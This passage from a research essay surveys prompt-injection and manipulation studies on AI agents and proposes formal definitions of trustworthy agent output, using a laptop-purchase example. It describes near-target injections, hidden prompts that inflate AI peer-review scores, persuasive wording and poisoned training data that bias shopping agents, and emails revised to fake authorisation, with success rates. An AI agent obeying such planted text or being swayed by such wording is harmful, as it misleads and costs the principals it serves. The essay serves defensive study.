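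Tests of prompt injection often use instructions to abandon the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler kind, which they call near-target prompt injection. Suppose a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An ordinary test might try to make the model print an unrelated word, while a near-target attack asks for the same announcement with the start time changed to 11 a.m.

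The researchers took legitimate tasks, including question answering, summarising and code completion, from ten existing datasets. For each task, a language model started from an acceptable answer and proposed similar answers that were wrong or harmful, along with instructions meant to make a model produce them. The researchers put each instruction at a random position in the document that the tested model had to read. Every model faced the same three attacks per task. A deviation didn't count if it also appeared without an attack. The fixed-target attacks in the table came from an existing collection and were meant to make the model do things such as advertise a product or send the user to a login page.

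| Model | Fixed target | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

The percentages give the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attacks succeeded. Every model was more vulnerable to near-target attacks, even Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained against injection. Human annotators checked a sample of the supposedly wrong answers and agreed that 91.3% were wrong. The rest may inflate the middle column slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the differences.

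In these language tasks the damage is in the text itself, a kind of harm that CaMeL does not aim to prevent. Gong and colleagues also tested agents that use tools. On AgentDojo, attacks seeking a wrong action succeeded on 7.5% to 32.4% of the places where the agent read injected text, against 1.5% to 5.9% for fixed targets. In one banking task, the user wants to schedule a payment of 50, the amount they usually pay for Spotify, and the attack changes it to 51. The agent has to read the transaction history to find the right amount, and that history contains the injected text. If reading it makes the whole conversation untrusted, both 50 and 51 are labelled untrusted, and a monitor that required a trusted amount would block the correct payment too. The agents ran without a monitor, so the success rates don't show how CaMeL or FIDES would have performed.

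Near-target attacks still contain an instruction, unlike the tilted comparison, in which B only describes its product. They may also have been easier to write than a real attack, because the model that generated them had an acceptable answer to work from.

### Reviewers that respond to presentation

Some scientists have already tried to influence AI reviewers of their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 public preprints with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable assessments or particular content.

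*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden instructions on 898 papers submitted to two leading AI conferences. Twelve models reviewed each paper twice, once without a hidden instruction and once with a single one added, with everything else kept the same. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, but its effect varied sharply between model families.

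Earlier results also varied. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that such manipulation can raise scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found an average rise of only about 0.35 across 1,441 papers. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect in a simple test on two papers, but the model rated both at 8 or above even without the hidden text, which left little room for an increase.

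Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's scores without a hidden instruction. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) kept the scientific content of papers fixed and repeatedly revised their presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Scores from repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28, so chance can't explain the rise. Scores rose with all three reviewing models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), and papers revised using one model's comments also scored higher with another. According to Wang and colleagues, changes to the discussion of results and related work were particularly effective. Some criticisms became milder or disappeared even though the weaknesses they described remained.

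*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that revising only the abstract raised the acceptance rating for over 60% of the 100 papers tested. The increase was statistically significant for roughly 38%, which is the more informative figure because random variation alone will raise some scores.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* partly accepts that a clearer paper deserves a higher score, but argues that the AI reviewers treated better presentation as if it were better science. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this reading, in which Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits that broke the scientific support for a paper's claims and 540 that left it intact. The AI reviewers' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of edit. A reviewer that rewards clarity should at least also detect when the argument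 no longer supports the claims.

### What wording is worth to a seller

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how far a seller's wording sways a shopping agent. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sentence to one of them, and asked which to recommend, allowing only "Left" or "Right" as an answer. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase is how much the sentence was worth.

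The audit ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. Each product carried the added sentence equally often and appeared equally often on each side. For headphones, a sentence calling the product a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of 12.9% in GPT-4o's choices. A recommendation from audio experts offset an increase of 19.8%, and a neutral sentence offset 2.0%.

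Those sentences carry information, and a sensible buyer might pay more for a popular or well-reviewed product. Another comparison rules out this explanation by stating the same fact in two ways. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The first wording was worth 22.3% to GPT-4o, 7.6% to Claude Sonnet and nothing to Llama-3.3-70B. The exact percentages are uncertain because each category had only six pairs of products and rephrasing the request moved some results by up to 8 points.

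Measuring each sentence's effect in money also reveals a weakness in simpler tests. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the neutral sentence almost every time, just as it did the product with the best-seller sentence. A test that recorded only how often it chose each product would have made the two sentences look equally powerful.

In more crowded markets, Allouah and colleagues told a second model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the rewrite with 200 after, using the same shuffled layouts. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. Some of these gains may be legitimate, since a better description can highlight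 a feature that buyers want.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of raising an item in a model's ranking. It tested each on up to 729 items, mostly products, and took the median result across ten shuffled orders. The most effective method repeatedly tested new wording against the ranking model, and moved an item up by the equivalent of about 1.6 places in a list of ten. Ordinary rewriting, without access to that model, moved an item up by at most about 1.1 places. The main ranking model was small (Llama-3.1-8B), and GPT-4o-mini's rankings were harder to change.

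Nimase and colleagues also used another model to judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. With its threshold set to flag 6% of the original descriptions, the model flagged only 10% of those rewritten to sound more authoritative, and the rewritten descriptions kept nearly all their advantage.

Images can have a similar effect. In a case study from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a subtly altered photo of a candy watch led ChatGPT's browsing agent to recommend the watch as "more premium" than its competitors. The case study gives no success rate.

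### Narrow answers, sources and cross-checks

Better engineering can prevent many of these failures. If an agent may answer only with a supplier's name, an attacker can't insert an account number or a false summary. If the agent must give a source for each fact, anyone can compare the announcement's 11 a.m. with the 10 a.m. in the planning notes. Checking a second source can catch a false claim in the first. In one controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, auditors' accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when they were given a research project's code, logs and execution traces as well as the paper.

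These measures work best on questions of fact. They have limits even there, because B may be the only source for B's delivery time. For the tilted comparison, suppose every fact has passed. A charges $1,000, delivers in 5 days and gives a 2-year warranty. B charges $1,040, delivers in 9 days and gives a 3-year warranty. C is worse than both on all three criteria. If each day of waiting costs the company $10 and each year of warranty is worth w dollars, the effective cost of a laptop is

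price + 10 × days − w × years

This comes to 1,050 − 2w for A and 1,130 − 3w for B, so B is better only if w is more than 80. Suppose the company, if asked, would value a year of warranty at $50. A then effectively costs $950 and B $980, so the agent should choose A.

B's brochure emphasizes peace of mind, and the agent gives the longer warranty more weight than everything else, in effect setting w above 80. Its answer is one of the three permitted names, every figure in its table has a source, and every cross-check succeeds. Restricting the answer further wouldn't help, since Buecheler and colleagues found large effects even when the only possible answers were two words.

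Now suppose B cuts its price by $50. Its effective cost falls to $930, and choosing B becomes correct. The answer still has the same type and label, and its sources are just as good. To distinguish the two purchases, a check must use B's price and a value for w, which the company never gave its agent.

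## Which definitions of secure or trustworthy agent output have been proposed?

In 2026 several research groups proposed definitions of security for agents. Most of them refer in some way to what the principal wants, which labels and permissions leave out. The laptop figures can be used to test these definitions. If a year of warranty is worth $50, A effectively costs $950 and B costs $980, which drops to $930 after B's price cut.

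### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues start from an analogy with compilers. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for CompCert, a C compiler. An agent similarly turns a request into tool calls, which should do what the user meant. They trace attacks to untrusted data and untrusted tools, and derive four properties that must all hold. They call the combination intent-to-execution integrity.

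- **Tool integrity:** every software component does only what it declares. An image-generation add-on that secretly copies the user's login keys violates this.
- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction. The user may also tell the agent to follow outside content, such as a recipe.
- **Data-flow integrity:** the values in tool calls respect rules about where data may come from and go. A debugging report that carries passwords to a colleague violates this.
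- **Judgment integrity:** the agent's decisions follow from the user's objectives, and untrusted data can't distort them.

The hijacked payment violates instruction integrity, because the order to pay the thief came from a brochure. The tilted comparison violates only judgment integrity, for which Qu and colleagues give a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. If someone adds δ to the data, judgment integrity requires

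J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every task-irrelevant δ. A change is task-irrelevant if it leaves the correct answer as it was.

With plain brochures, the agent picks A. B's language about peace of mind doesn't change any price, date or warranty, so A remains the correct answer and an agent that switches to B violates the condition. The price cut makes B the correct answer, so the condition doesn't forbid the switch. Noninterference would forbid both the language and the price cut from influencing the agent's choice.

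Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are jointly sufficient by considering the three things an agent can do at each step: reason, construct an action or execute one. Judgment integrity prevents untrusted data from distorting the agent's reasoning. When the agent constructs an action, instruction integrity prevents it from choosing a tool call that the user didn't want, and data-flow integrity prevents it from filling the call with data from a forbidden source. When the agent executes the action, tool integrity prevents the tool from doing something undeclared.

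This argument is only as complete as its list of what can go wrong at each step. For the reasoning step, the list includes only the untrusted data that the agent reads and omits defects in the model.

### An agent that is consistently wrong

An agent that always buys from B, whatever the brochures contain, satisfies the formula. The formula requires only that the decision stay the same, even if it is wrong.

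Whether the poisoned model satisfies the formula therefore depends on how the poison works. If the planted preference outweighs everything in the brochures, the model satisfies the formula even though every purchase serves B. If the preference appears only when B's brochure contains a trigger phrase, adding the phrase changes the choice and violates the formula. Qu and colleagues also state the property in words, requiring decisions to derive from "user-aligned objectives". A preference that B planted clearly fails that description, even in the first case, which the formula allows.

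The formula also flags some improvements as violations. Suppose the agent would pick B because of an arithmetic error, but a reminder in A's brochure to add up the full cost makes it recheck and pick A. The reminder supplies no fact about the laptops and leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the correction violates judgment integrity. The formula doesn't include who wrote δ or who gained from it.

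Deciding which changes are task-irrelevant is also hard. Suppose B falsely promises delivery in 4 days when it takes 9. A is still the better purchase, but a careful reader with only the brochures would calculate B's effective cost as 1,040 + 40 − 150 = $930 and choose B. Qu and colleagues refer to "the ground-truth answer that a correct reasoner would produce", but here the true answer is A and the reasoner would produce B.

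Sales claims cause a similar difficulty. A buyer in a hurry might reasonably care that only a few laptops are left in stock. Buecheler and colleagues could isolate the effect of presentation only by stating the same fact in two ways, and in most of B's brochure, fact and presentation can't be separated that neatly.

Qu and colleagues rated the designs of 11 defences and found that none covered all four properties. CaMeL fully enforced instruction and data-flow integrity but provided neither judgment nor tool integrity. Five of the defences partly protected judgment, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text, and the other six did not protect it.

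They acknowledge that judgment integrity may seem too vague to be useful, but reply that defining it at least identifies a gap that existing defences overlook. That is a fair reason to research it, but a company couldn't use the formula to test a purchase until it had decided what the right purchase was.

### Counting only authorised facts

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, offer a narrower definition that replaces "task-irrelevant" with a condition that is easier to check. They study typed decision models (such as TypeSafe's Jev), which return only a probability, an option or a score. The question fixes a rule R, the record of the case supplies the facts F, and the correct decision is R(F). A change in the decision is legitimate if and only if it results from an authorised source changing the facts. Any other change is manipulation.

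This definition, like the experiments that changed only a seller's wording, identifies some errors without anyone having to judge the new decision. If a model's decision based on the record is correct, and it changes after outsiders add comments with no new facts, the new decision must be wrong.

Wang and colleagues had one language model write such comments and another discard any that added a fact. The comments reversed 34.7% of the 216 decisions that Jev had got right, or 30.1% after excluding comments in which an independent model found new facts. An earlier attack reversed 56.6%, but only 10.9% after the same check. Most of its successful comments had added facts, so the new decisions might have been correct. Jev was most vulnerable on questions that call for an overall judgment of a long story, where comments that passed the check reversed 59.7% of its correct decisions, compared with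 17.6% on yes-or-no reading questions. A comparison of three suppliers is probably closer to the long-story questions.

Their defence, the Provenance Gate, reruns the model's decision without the unauthorised text and uses that answer. They prove that the text can't affect the result, provided the application labels its sources correctly and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. When they replayed the 75 successful attacks on Jev, the gate blocked all of them. Four defences that relied on warnings, markers or a repeated question blocked between 41% and 57%.

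To use the gate for the laptop purchase, the company would have to split each brochure, entering the price, delivery time and warranty in the record as facts the supplier is authorised to state and treating the sales prose as outside comment. The gate would then return A in the tilted comparison, if the model can rank the suppliers correctly from the facts alone. It would return B after the price cut. If the company instead treated the whole brochure as unauthorised, the gate would remove the price cut along with the sales prose.

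Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate repeats the model's errors. Either an honest mistake or a planted preference can make B win on the facts alone, in which case the decision doesn't change and the definition has nothing to classify. The gate also ignores an outside comment that correctly points out an error, unless an authorised reviewer passes it on.

### Identical text in different contexts

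*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, by Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian, adapts contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to agents' actions. The theory evaluates an information flow against the norms of its setting, based on the sender, receiver, subject, type of information, and transmission principle (the condition under which the flow is allowed).

Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the head did approve it, but the same email is an attack if the sender made up the approval. A defence that ignores every such claim will also block genuine refunds.

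Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version said the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other invited a reply. Two injection detectors given only the emails scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a reply was appropriate depended on the user's request. When the user hadn't authorised a reply, a standard Llama model still replied to 54.0% of the emails that said it had permission, and a version of the same model trained to resist injection replied to 88.2%.

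In the hijacked payment, whoever planted the text falsely claims authority over the company's money. The tilted comparison involves no such false claim. B sends a sales brochure to a buyer that wanted one, and the norms of selling allow a good deal of flattery. Under contextual integrity, people can also ask whether a norm serves the interests of those affected and the purpose of the setting. Someone could argue on those grounds that wording tuned to sway a model defeats the purpose of a comparison. I find that argument persuasive, but the theory has no test to settle it.

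### Why agents may always remain vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit on what any agent can do with claims it can't check. If an attacker makes a situation where an action is inappropriate look identical to the agent to one where it is appropriate, the agent has to take the action with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

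B's price cut fits this pattern if the agent can't confirm it. The agent should choose B if the announcement is true and A if it's false. If the agent obtains a binding quote, it can tell the two situations apart, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't prove that every deployment contains such a pair of situations. The "always" in the paper's title rests on an informal argument that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

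The tilted comparison can also produce an identical pair, because the agent doesn't know what the company wants. B is correct if the company values a year of warranty at more than $80, and A is correct if it values a year at $50, but the brochures are the same in both cases. The company can remove the ambiguity by giving its agent the figure. If the agent still chooses B at $50 a year, it has misused evidence it had, which the theorem doesn't address.

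In the paper's experiments, a language model repeatedly revised emails to make an unauthorised reply look as if the user had approved it. An assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% when the emails were unrevised. These results are for an assistant that could not check who had approved what.

Clearer instructions helped in another test, where the same email thread contained a permitted request and a forbidden one. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of cases, but in 12% when the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 34% to zero.

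### Authorisation and alignment with the task

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, try to write the whole context into a formula. Their execution context contains the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and observations, its memory, the state of its environment, the authenticated sources and the permissions. An action is secure in that context if it meets four conditions:

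- task alignment: the user's objective is permitted, and the agent's actions so far serve it
- action alignment: the action itself serves that objective
- source authorisation: the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources, or the action serves the objective anyway
- data isolation: information moves only where the permissions allow.

The conditions rely on oracle functions, which are ideal tests that real systems can only approximate. One, Hₐ, returns 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 otherwise. Another identifies which inputs acted as instructions. Indirect prompt injection occurs when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and Hₐ = 0. A recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F isn't an injection, because it serves the user's request to cook.

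The formula is flawed because source authorisation can never be the only condition that fails. Action alignment already requires Hₐ = 1, and source authorisation holds whenever Hₐ = 1. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping agent gets its instruction about which payment card to use from a recipe page. Siu and colleagues call this a source violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, but the action would be secure under their formula.

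For the laptop purchase, the framework's verdict depends almost entirely on Hₐ. If paying any approved supplier serves the objective, every payment to B passes. If only paying the best supplier serves it, the framework flags the tilted comparison, the poisoned model and the honest mistake, but passes the price cut.

Identifying the instructions behind a payment doesn't distinguish the honest mistake from the tilted comparison, because Siu and colleagues count any input that caused the action as an instruction, and the brochures helped cause both payments. They acknowledge that influence is a matter of degree and that tracing it inside a model is an unsolved problem. They exclude training-time attacks from their scope, although a strict Hₐ would still reject the poisoned model's payment.

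In a later paper, *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) simplified their definition of indirect prompt injection to a violation of source authorisation alone. One of them went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and thought of a plausible legitimate reason for each action. For example, changing who receives a recurring payment is an attack if a stranger orders it, but a tenant might routinely do the same when updating the rent after a billing change. These scenarios are invented, so they don't show how common legitimate uses are, but they do support the claim that an action's content alone can't identify an attack.

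The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a brochure includes a request for buyers to quote an order code with their deposit. Quoting the code serves the purchase, so the request isn't an injection under the earlier framework. Under *Position*, the agent has obeyed an unauthorised source unless the company allows suppliers to set such details. The tilted comparison contains no command, so the simpler definition gives no reason to call it an injection.

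### Security as a game

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, by Federico Villa and colleagues, defines security the way cryptographers do, by describing a game and measuring how often an adversary can win it. The definition uses a predicate φ(prompt, context, result), which is true when the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. In the laptop purchase, the prompt is the company's request, the context is the brochures, and the result is the payment. At $50 a year for the warranty, φ is true for paying A before the price cut and for paying B after it.

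A completeness game sets the baseline. A system is p-complete if its result satisfies φ with probability at least p, whichever efficient procedure chooses the prompt and context. In the security game, an adversary may have the power to alter the training data, inspect the model, query it or supply context. The adversary wins if the result violates φ. Its advantage is

Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p)

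Suppose the agent is 0.9-complete. If B can query the model and tune a brochure until the agent chooses wrongly 70% of the time, B's advantage is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The system is secure to level ε if no efficient adversary has an advantage greater than ε.

Because the adversary may alter the training data, this definition covers the poisoned model directly. A further predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. Villa and colleagues don't specify ψ in general, and the choice affects which poisoning attacks count. If every text about B's laptops came from B, one could argue that any model would have made the same error and that the win is therefore trivial.

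The baseline also hides some attacks, because completeness covers every efficient way of choosing the context, including writing persuasive brochures. An adversary who can supply brochures but can't query or inspect the model therefore never has a positive advantage, even if the agent falls for the brochures every time; the failures reduce p instead. A company would learn more by measuring p on ordinary brochures and then comparing the error rate on hostile ones.

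Villa and colleagues state that φ "is not implementable". They argue that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for complex, general-purpose systems. For example, if you ask an assistant when your next meeting is, "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but useless. Defining φ can be easier for a narrow task, such as the company's laptop purchase, where it takes only simple arithmetic once the company has put a value on the warranty.

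Someone must also decide whose φ to use. Villa and colleagues note that users, developers and regulators may disagree, and that a model built to claim that elephants can fly would meet its developer's objectives. Similarly, a shopping agent whose developer takes money to promote B could satisfy the developer's φ and still fail its principal.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a much simpler predicate that software can check. It compares a harmless document with one that contains an injected request for a random marker, and counts a violation if the marker appears in the answer. This detects obedience to an injected instruction, but would miss a biased choice of B, which would contain no marker.

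Villa and colleagues also prove that designers can divide φ between two models, one that proposes a result and one that accepts or rejects it. If each model is complete and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and secure for both parts together. The judging model is about as complex as the proposing model, so the company would still have to find out whether it could trust the judging model.

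### The five purchases

The table assumes that the company values a year of warranty at $50 and lets suppliers state their own prices, and that Hₐ and φ accept only a payment to the best supplier. A definition that accepts the honest mistake distinguishes it from the cases the definition flags.

| Case | Intent-to-execution integrity | Authorised facts | Contextual integrity | Execution context with Hₐ | Security game with φ |
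|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Tilted comparison | Flag | Flag | Depends on the norms for sales language | Flag | Flag |
| Poisoned model | Pass if the model always picks B | Pass if B wins on the facts alone | Not addressed | Flag | Flag, unless ψ excludes it |
| Honest mistake | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag, not separated | Flag, separated only by error rates over many purchases |
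| Honest price cut | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

None of these definitions depends on who benefits. Judgment integrity and φ fail in the same way whether B's wording wins B the order or causes it to go to C instead.

*SoK* (2026) does include the attacker's aim in its definition of prompt injection. The adversary has an objective O, and a fixed test, JUDGE, decides whether the model's response R achieves O in violation of the system's policy. The adversary looks for the injected text x with the highest chance of success:

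sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true]

If B's objective is to receive the order, a payment to C doesn't count as a success. But the definition covers only text that the model treats as a high-authority instruction, so it doesn't apply to the tilted comparison.

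## What would a faithful definition of trustworthy output need?

To describe all five laptop purchases correctly, a definition has to include both the correct answer, as judgment integrity does, and the adversary's aim, as *SoK* does. It also needs a few more parts.

### What the five purchases require

A faithful definition needs a specification of which purchase is correct, because the correct choice differs between the tilted comparison and the honest price cut. It also has to compare what the agent did with what it would have done without the adversary, because the tilted comparison and the honest mistake can produce identical outputs.

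In both the poisoned model and the honest mistake, all three brochures are honest and the model has a defect. The cases differ in whether B caused the defect, so the adversary's possible moves must include planting training text as well as writing brochures. An agent can be secure against a supplier who only writes brochures but not against one who also plants training text, so calling it secure means little without stating which moves the claim covers.

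The definition has to measure how far a change advances the adversary's own goal, because if B's wording backfires and sends the order to C, the output doesn't serve B. It also needs probabilities, because an agent that makes random slips will sometimes pay B anyway, and a single payment doesn't show how much B's wording raised the chance of paying B.

### A candidate definition

The definition below is new here, but all its parts come from existing work. Let x be the facts of the purchase, including what the company values, and let S(x) be the correct answer. A move m is something the adversary could do, such as rewriting a brochure, planting training text, or both. M(x) is the stated set of moves that leave S(x) unchanged, and m₀ is the baseline, in which the adversary does nothing. Y(m), which is partly random, is the agent's output after move m. The functions u_A and u_P give the value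 of an output to the adversary and to the principal.

The first quantity is the adversary's advantage, the largest rise in expected utility that the adversary can achieve:

Adv(x) = sup over m in M(x) of { E[u_A(Y(m))] − E[u_A(Y(m₀))] }

E is the average over the agent's randomness. The supremum, written sup, is the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest one. The second quantity is the principal's expected loss compared with the correct answer:

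Loss(x, m) = u_P(x, S(x)) − E[u_P(x, Y(m))]

A move subverts the output if it raises both the adversary's expected utility and the principal's expected loss. A company could call its agent's output trustworthy if no move in M(x) raises both by more than a small amount and the loss stays below a limit the company has chosen.

The definition needs both A's advantage and the company's loss. Suppose A's brochure includes a reminder to add up the full cost, and this cuts the agent's wrong choices from 20% to 5%. A now wins 15 percentage points more often, an advantage of 0.15. But the company's loss falls, so A has helped the company without subverting anything.

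### B's brochure, with invented numbers

The percentages in this example are invented. As before, A effectively costs $950 a laptop and B costs $980. Every wrong choice is B and loses $30 a laptop. B's utility is 1 if it wins the order and 0 if it doesn't, and B can't write a more effective brochure than the altered one.

| Model | B's brochure | B wrongly chosen | B's gain over the baseline | Expected loss per laptop |
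|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Plain | 20% | 0 (baseline) | $6.00 |
| Clean | Altered | 65% | 0.45 | $19.50 |
| Poisoned | Plain | 65% | 0.45 | $19.50 |
| Poisoned | Altered | 80% | 0.60 | $24.00 |

If B can only write brochures, its advantage over the clean model is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. A different model might wrongly choose B 20% of the time with either brochure. B's advantage would then be zero, but the company would still lose an average of $6 a laptop. This is the honest mistake, and the company should look for a more accurate model instead of blaming B.

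The price cut makes B the correct answer, so the cut isn't in M(x) and doesn't count toward B's advantage. The company's loss is recalculated using the new prices, $930 for B and $950 for A. If the agent ignores the cut and picks A in a tenth of its runs, the company's expected loss is $2 a laptop. A defence that discards honest offers along with manipulation therefore increases the company's measured loss.

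The thief's utility in the hijacked payment is the money stolen. If the planted text works in 5% of runs and the deposit is $20,000, the thief's advantage is $1,000. Measuring utility instead of counting successes lets the company compare a rare, large theft with frequent small losses.

If the company compares the poisoned model with itself, changing only B's brochure, B appears to gain 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. This makes the poisoned model look safer than the clean one, because most of B's gain is already in the baseline. The right baseline is a model that the developer trained in the same way but without B's planted text. Because training results vary from run to run, the baseline should ideally be the average of several such models, which is far more than a laptop buyer could afford.

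The reference agent in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, which runs under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content, is a baseline that is easier to obtain, and it works for injected commands. For the tilted comparison, the equivalent would be a model that reads persuasive prose and is never wrongly swayed by it, which nobody knows how to build. The paper also notes that a monitor that denies every call counts as secure, since it blocks the reference agent just as often, so someone must check task completion separately. The candidate definition covers this through the principal's loss, because an agent that never pays anyone gives B no advantage but also gets the company no laptops.

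### Cryptographic advantage and gain functions

Cryptographers often define advantage through a guessing game. In *AgentSecBench*, for example, a hidden random bit decides whether the agent receives a harmless document or an adversarial one. Suppose such a bit chooses between B's plain and altered brochures, and an observer learns only whether B won the order. The observer guesses "altered" if B won and "plain" otherwise, and is right with probability

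½ × 0.65 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.725

Random guessing would be right half the time. Cryptographers commonly rescale the result so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1, which gives 2 × 0.725 − 1 = 0.45, the same as B's advantage.

The attack success rate that most agent benchmarks use has no such baseline. *RAISED*, for example, defines it as the share of attacked runs whose final state meets the attacker's goal. For B's altered brochure, the rate would be 65%, which includes orders that B would have won anyway. The missing baseline hardly matters for the hijacked payment, because an agent almost never sends money to a thief without an attack.

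Researchers in quantitative information flow, who measure how much a system reveals about its secrets, describe an adversary's aims with a gain function. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, explain that g(w, x) is the benefit to an adversary who takes action w when the secret is x. If pₓ is the probability that the secret is x, the most the adversary can expect to gain is

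V_g(p) = max over w of Σₓ pₓ g(w, x)

Leakage is how much this value rises once the adversary sees the system's output. Suppose a secret has four equally likely possibilities, and the adversary gains 1 for guessing it correctly. The expected gain is 0.25 before the adversary sees the output and 0.5 if the output narrows the secret to two possibilities, so the leakage is 0.25. Other gain functions can allow several guesses or make some secrets more valuable than others.

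B's advantage is similarly the most that B can get minus what B would get anyway. However, a gain function in this theory rewards an adversary for learning something, while u_A rewards the adversary for what the agent does. Using utility also avoids a weakness of contamination, which counts bits of influence regardless of their value.

### Whether B's wording caused one order

A company deciding whether to drop B as a supplier wants to know if B's wording caused a particular order. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) calls this actual causation and distinguishes it from type causation, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An advantage of 0.45 is a general claim about the agent rather than a claim about any one order.

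Lawyers commonly ask whether a result would have happened but for the alleged cause. The company can't observe the same purchase with and without the altered wording, but it can draw a conclusion from many test runs. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove limits on what such data imply. Suppose the company assigns plain and altered brochures to its tests at random. Of the wrong orders that follow an altered brochure, the proportion that would not have occurred with the plain one is at least

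(0.65 − 0.20) / 0.65 ≈ 69%

The proportion is exactly 69% if the altered wording never loses B an order that the plain wording would have won. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 100%. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that these limits are the tightest the two rates allow, though further information about each case can narrow them. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often assigned responsibility when exposure at least doubles a risk. B's wording multiplies the risk by 3.25, so the wording more likely than not caused any given wrong order, provided the real purchase resembles the tests.

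The company could also rerun the disputed purchase with a plain brochure and the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* pair runs in a similar way. The result would be harder to interpret for a real language model. Changing a few words alters the probabilities at every later step, so the same seed may produce a different answer for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

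The but-for test can also fail. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it. Similarly, suppose B's altered wording decides the laptop comparison, but B has also poisoned the model so that it would have chosen B without that wording. The but-for test would then not count the wording as a cause of B's win.

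Judea Pearl and Halpern developed a definition that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is a cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

- the event and the result both happened
- there are some other facts such that, if we hold them as they actually were and change the event, the result no longer happens
- no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The planted preference did not decide the outcome of this purchase. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the altered wording, A wins, so the wording caused the order. Removing the planted training text makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed, so that text did not cause the order. Measuring the advantage doesn't require this analysis, because its baseline removes the wording and the planted text together, so neither can hide the other's effect.

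The verdict depends on how we describe the agent's workings. Halpern defines causation relative to a chosen causal model, so judgments of actual causation are subjective to some extent, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. For a language model, the claim that the wording "decided" the comparison before the preference could act is a hypothesis about billions of numbers, and B's lawyers could propose a different hypothesis.

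### Three objections

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is right, and that people can at most show that it is useful. The candidate definition should also have to be useful, and there are serious doubts about whether anyone could use it.

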